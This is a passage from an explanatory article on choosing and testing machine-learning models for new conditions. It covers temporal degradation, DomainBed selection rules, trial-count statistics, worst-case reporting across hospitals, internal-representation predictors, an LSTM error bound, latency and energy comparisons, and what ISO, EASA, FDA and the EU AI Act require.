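The recurrent networks had the largest error on later reviews when trained on data up to early 2014, but the smallest when trained on data up to 2020. The reason is unclear, because a later cutoff means both more training data and fewer years to predict. A full table of errors by training cutoff and test period can help separate the two, since engineers can use it to compare models on the same test period or at the same distance from their cutoffs.

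Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that score best at training time often hold up worst afterwards. This is true if holding up is measured by the drop in score. On the portraits, the largest CNN lost 13.7 points on future years and the smallest feed-forward network lost 7.1, but the CNN still scored higher on those years, at 79.0% against 62.3%. In the published figures, the 12 networks trained from scratch rank in the same order on current and future portraits (Kendall's tau is 1). On the reviews, 8 of the 66 pairs of networks change order, which gives a tau of about 0.76. ClimaX, the climate emulator, also degraded the most but stayed the most accurate. The score on future data is the better guide for choosing a model, and the drop is more useful for deciding how soon to retrain it.

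The average over all future years hides how the models' ranking changes over time. Holzinger and Colletti report that the accuracy curves for the portraits converge and then cross as the gap from the training years grows, so the early leaders lose their advantage in the most distant years, when every model's accuracy is close to chance.

A model's score can also change because data from the test period is easier or harder to classify. CNNs trained on portraits up to 1978 did 5.3 points better on portraits from later years than on those from 1978, presumably because the later ones were easier. To measure ageing alone, engineers need to compare the model with a second one trained on data from the test period, just as a hospital should compare an imported model with a local one.

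Pretraining can undermine a test that trains models on older data and evaluates them on newer data. All the text models worked from the outputs of RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, so even those "trained up to 2014" had a component that had learned from later text. Anyone running such a test should also check the dates of the pretraining data. The study is further limited as evidence about architecture because it didn't match the families for size and reports no significance tests. On the scientific papers, the four families trained on the task scored within about a point of one another and lost similar amounts, so that ranking gives little reason to choose one over another.

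### The rule for choosing a model

Each candidate architecture comes in many versions, with different learning rates, sizes and training lengths. The rule for choosing which version of each goes into the final comparison can change the ranking.

Research on domain generalisation looks for training methods that help a model in environments it has not seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) noted that earlier studies were hard to compare fairly because they used different datasets, architectures and selection rules. They built a common test called DomainBed and ran nine methods on seven datasets under three selection rules. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, matched the state of the art on all seven datasets when they implemented it carefully. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing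 its settings.

One rule uses held-out records from the training environments. Another withholds a whole training environment for validation. The third, called oracle selection, uses data from the test environment itself. Suppose one architecture has these invented accuracies with three different settings:

| Setting | Held-out records, training hospitals | Withheld validation hospital | Test hospital |
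|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 78% | 76% |
| 2 | 93% | 84% | 83% |
| 3 | 91% | 82% | 86% |

The same architecture scores 76%, 83% or 86% at the test hospital, depending on the rule used to select the model. A rival that scores 80% there would rank above it under the first rule and below it under the other two. Oracle selection gives the highest figure, but it requires labelled data from the test hospital, which is supposed to be new. DomainBed recommended that researchers label such results clearly and limit access to the test environment.

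*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) supports the concern about the first rule, reporting that versions of a model with high accuracy on held-out training data often did badly in the test environment. The paper suggests this may be because the validation data contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so selection favours the versions that use them most. The intensive-care study supports the other half of DomainBed's result in a safety-critical field. In that study, none of five methods designed for new hospitals was consistently better than ordinary training.

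DomainBed compared training methods, but its lesson also applies to architectures. Withholding a validation environment is usually the best of the three rules when there are enough environments. If there are only a few, engineers can withhold each in turn. Every candidate should also get the same number of tuning attempts. If random variation moves validation scores by a standard deviation of one point, the best of 5 equally good versions will look 1.2 points better than average, and the best of 40 will look 2.2 points better. Candidates' settings can differ, since a recipe developed for CNNs can handicap a transformer.

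After tuning, each architecture needs several training runs with different seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.9 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.3 points, so five runs per architecture are too few to reliably detect a one-point difference. The trained model chosen for deployment also needs its own test, because models with the same architecture can differ widely, as the tumour detectors did.

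### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose model A succeeds in 90% of trials and model B in 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, engineers need, for each model, about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With these rates, this comes to 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 trials per model. With 40 trials per model, as in the MIT drone flights, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in four. Telling a 95% rate from a 90% rate takes more than 400 trials per model.

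Testing both models on the same scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed. Suppose A alone succeeds in 12% of scenarios, B alone succeeds in 2%, and both succeed or both fail in the rest. The gap is still 10 points, but about 110 shared scenarios are enough to detect it, because scenarios that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise to the comparison. Repeating the same scenario is easy in a simulator but hard outdoors, where the light and wind change between flights.

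A safety case often depends on failures that never occurred in testing. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. A claim of less than 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 failure-free trials, and a single failure in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000. These limits apply only to the conditions sampled. A car that completes 3,000 dry daytime runs without failing could still fail on half of its runs at night.

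The formulas also assume independent trials, which flights at the same site usually aren't. If m trials come from each site and the correlation between trials at the same site is ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If results from the same site have a correlation of 0.1, 200 flights, with 40 at each of five sites, give about as much information as 41 independent flights. Adding sites would help far more than adding flights at the same five.

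### Reporting every environment and the worst one

These invented accuracies for two models at five hospitals show how an average can mislead:

| Hospital | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 88% |
| 2 | 91% | 88% |
| 3 | 90% | 88% |
| 4 | 89% | 88% |
| 5 | 80% | 86% |
| Average | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Worst | 80% | 86% |

Model A has the better average and B the better worst case, which usually matters more for a system that could miss disease.

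Engineers can estimate how uncertain the ranking is by resampling the hospitals. They draw five hospitals at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculate the averages, and repeat this thousands of times. Model A has the better average in about 71% of these draws, which is weak evidence that it would also lead across other similar hospitals. If engineers resampled individual patients instead, with 1,000 patients per hospital and the models' outputs differing for a tenth of them, A would lead in about 96% of draws. That figure applies only to new patients at the same five hospitals.

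Resampling only five environments gives imprecise estimates, which is another reason to report every result. The worst score can also be low by chance. If a model's true success rate is 80% in each of ten environments, and engineers run 20 trials in each, there is a 60% chance that at least one environment will show 65% or less. They should therefore run new trials in the worst-scoring environment before rejecting a model because of it. For models that forecast probabilities, the same tables should use a proper scoring rule.

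### Predicting failure from inside the model

Data from new conditions are often expensive to label, and sometimes they don't exist yet. Some researchers therefore look inside a network for signs that it will generalise badly.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, by Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, measures how a network arranges familiar images internally. One measure is the effective dimension of each class, roughly the number of independent directions in which the network's features for, say, dogs vary. Among several CNN designs trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, networks with a higher dimension usually did better on another dataset, CIFAR-100. One sentence in the poster states the reverse, but the correlations and the proposed explanation, that failing networks have compressed each class too much, both fit the relation given here.

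They then took 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights, an older one and a newer one that is more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted which weights would do better on each of nine other image datasets. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37.22% of the time, while the internal measures were right 73.02% of the time. The 37.22% matches 67 of the 180 possible comparisons, but no whole number out of 180 gives 73.02%, so the internal measures may not have given a prediction in every case.

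The result is a reason not to choose weights by benchmark accuracy, but Chou and colleagues didn't measure failure in use. They trained a new final layer on labelled images from each new dataset, which tests whether a network's features can be reused for other classes. They also compared two versions of each architecture, which doesn't show that the measures can rank a CNN against a transformer.

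The vision-transformer study *Inside-Out* uses a network's circuits, the internal connections that most affect its outputs, to predict its accuracy on new kinds of image. On PACS, a dataset with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, the researchers trained many networks on each style and tested them on the other three, which gave 12 tests. In 11 of these, one circuit measure explained more of the variation in accuracy on the new style than accuracy on the training style did. The average R² was 0.86 for the circuit measure and 0.77 for accuracy on the training style.

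When choosing a model, ranking the candidates correctly matters more than how closely a measure fits their accuracy. The average Kendall's tau with accuracy on the new style was 0.72 for accuracy on familiar data and 0.73 for the circuit measure, so knowing the circuits would hardly have improved the choice. The circuit measure seems better at estimating how far accuracy will fall, which is useful for deciding whether to deploy at all. The study covers only vision transformers, so it can't show whether the measure works across architectures.

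*Inside-Out* also uses changes in the circuits to monitor a model after deployment. To decide how large a change should raise an alarm, the researchers tested the model on images with artificial fog, snow, blur and cartoon effects. The threshold is reliable only to the extent that these effects resemble the changes that occur in deployment.

No method of this kind can detect concept shift from unlabelled inputs, so a small labelled sample from the new place remains necessary.

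### An analytic bound for LSTMs

A mathematical guarantee would be a stronger substitute for new data. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization for a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive a limit on how much an LSTM's error can grow when its inputs change. They record the network's internal state s as it processes data and fit a linear model to it:

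sₜ = A·sₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ

Here xₜ is the input at time t, and A and B are fitted matrices. The method represents new conditions as a disturbance added to the inputs, then calculates the linear model's gain, which is the largest factor by which the model can amplify a disturbance as it passes from the inputs to the state.

For a single state with A = 0.8 and B = 0.5, the worst disturbance is constant. The state keeps 80% of each past effect from one step to the next, so the effects add up to a gain of 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A disturbance with a total size of 0.4 (the square root of its summed squares) can move the state by at most 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

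The limit on the change in average error is

L × (β + G × √(τ + 1) × gain × α)

where α is the size of the disturbance, β is how much the true outcome changes, τ is the number of past states that the output layer also uses, and G and L limit how strongly the output responds to the state and the error to the output. A separate version covers squared error.

Termehchi and colleagues tested the bound on an LSTM that predicts a Californian building's electricity use a day ahead. They added three kinds of artificial disturbance to the data, and the error never exceeded the bound. An earlier bound stopped applying once the disturbance passed about 0.35 kW. They also used the linear model to design a correction to the LSTM's inputs, which cut the mean squared error by 75% under one kind of disturbance and 59% under another. In those tests, they assumed that the disturbance left the true electricity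 use unchanged, as a faulty sensor would.

The proof's main weakness is that it treats the fitted linear model as if it were the LSTM. An LSTM's gates make it nonlinear, and a gate that opens only for unusually large inputs could amplify a disturbance more than the fitted model predicts. The proof doesn't allow for this error, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for the real network. The experiment covers one network, one building and one year, and the engineer has to supply α, the least known quantity in a new place. A bound for one architecture also can't rank it against others. The ceiling on an LSTM's flood predictions is a more modest result, but it follows exactly from the network's weights.

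### Latency and energy

Some models are too slow or use too much energy to deploy, however well they generalise. The most successful driving policy in the simulator study took more than two seconds per decision. Engineers can first remove every model that exceeds the time or energy limit, then compare accuracy among the rest.

*Energy and Latency First* (Bothe, Saffar and Varshney, 2026) applied this approach to models that predict when a phone will switch from one mobile cell to another, which have to make a prediction every 40 milliseconds. The paper judged speed by the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of predictions finish, because an average can hide late ones. At 25 predictions a second, a model that is late 1% of the time is late once every four seconds on average. The results for four of the eight models follow. F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that are right with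 the share of events it catches, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | F1 | 99th percentile | Energy per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.974 | 0.38 ms | 4.9 mJ |
| CNN | 0.914 | 1.10 ms | 16.2 mJ |
| Transformer | 0.870 | 0.90 ms | 14.6 mJ |
| LSTM | 0.785 | 0.73 ms | 11.7 mJ |

All eight models met the deadline easily, so only energy use could change the choice. Among the three neural networks, the more accurate ones used more energy. With a limit of 15 millijoules per prediction, the transformer would replace the CNN as the best network, and with a limit of 12, only the LSTM would remain. At 25 predictions a second, the CNN alone would drain a 15 watt-hour battery in about 37 hours, and the LSTM in about 51. The trees were the most accurate of all the models and used the least energy, so they would remain the best choice under any energy limit they met.

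Energy comparisons also depend on how engineers run the test. When Bothe and colleagues ran predictions continuously, the trees used about a tenth of the CNN's energy. With pauses between bursts of predictions, as on a phone, the trees used about a third of the CNN's energy, because the processor also consumes power while idle. These figures are estimates based on how busy a server processor was, so only the relative values are likely to carry over to a phone.

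The accuracies may also be unreliable. The data come from one simulated city, and each example is a window of eight measurements, seven of which it shares with the next window. The researchers appear to have divided these windows at random between training and test data, which would put near-copies in both. Such near-copies inflated the scores of tree methods on the icebreaker's fuel records and may have done the same here. A test on phones in another city could change the accuracy ranking, but the energy figures would probably stay about the same.

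### What official texts ask for

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in 2024, for systems that assist or work with people. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. Neither agency's guidance is law, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

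| Text | Operating conditions | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Specify the function, its limits and the conditions it is meant for | Test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| EASA guidance | Define the operational design domain and show that the data cover it | Give bounds on generalisation and verify the model's stability and its behaviour in adverse conditions |
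| FDA draft guidance | Describe the intended patients, users and clinical setting | Test on independent, representative data and report results for subgroups, with their uncertainty |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Left mainly to other articles, which require data suited to the setting of use | Reach an appropriate level throughout the system's life and resist errors and faults in the system or its surroundings |

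Article 15 does not yet apply, because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act doesn't apply Article 15 directly to cars or civil aircraft, but EU lawmakers are supposed to build its requirements into the separate rules for those sectors.

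None of the four texts requires developers to compare candidate architectures on out-of-distribution data. EASA comes closest in its guidance, where it asks applicants to document their requirements for selecting a model and to give bounds on its generalisation. The texts mainly cover the finished system. A developer could therefore choose between an LSTM and a transformer by their scores on a random split, reject the one that would have done better in new conditions, and still comply if the other passes the required tests.
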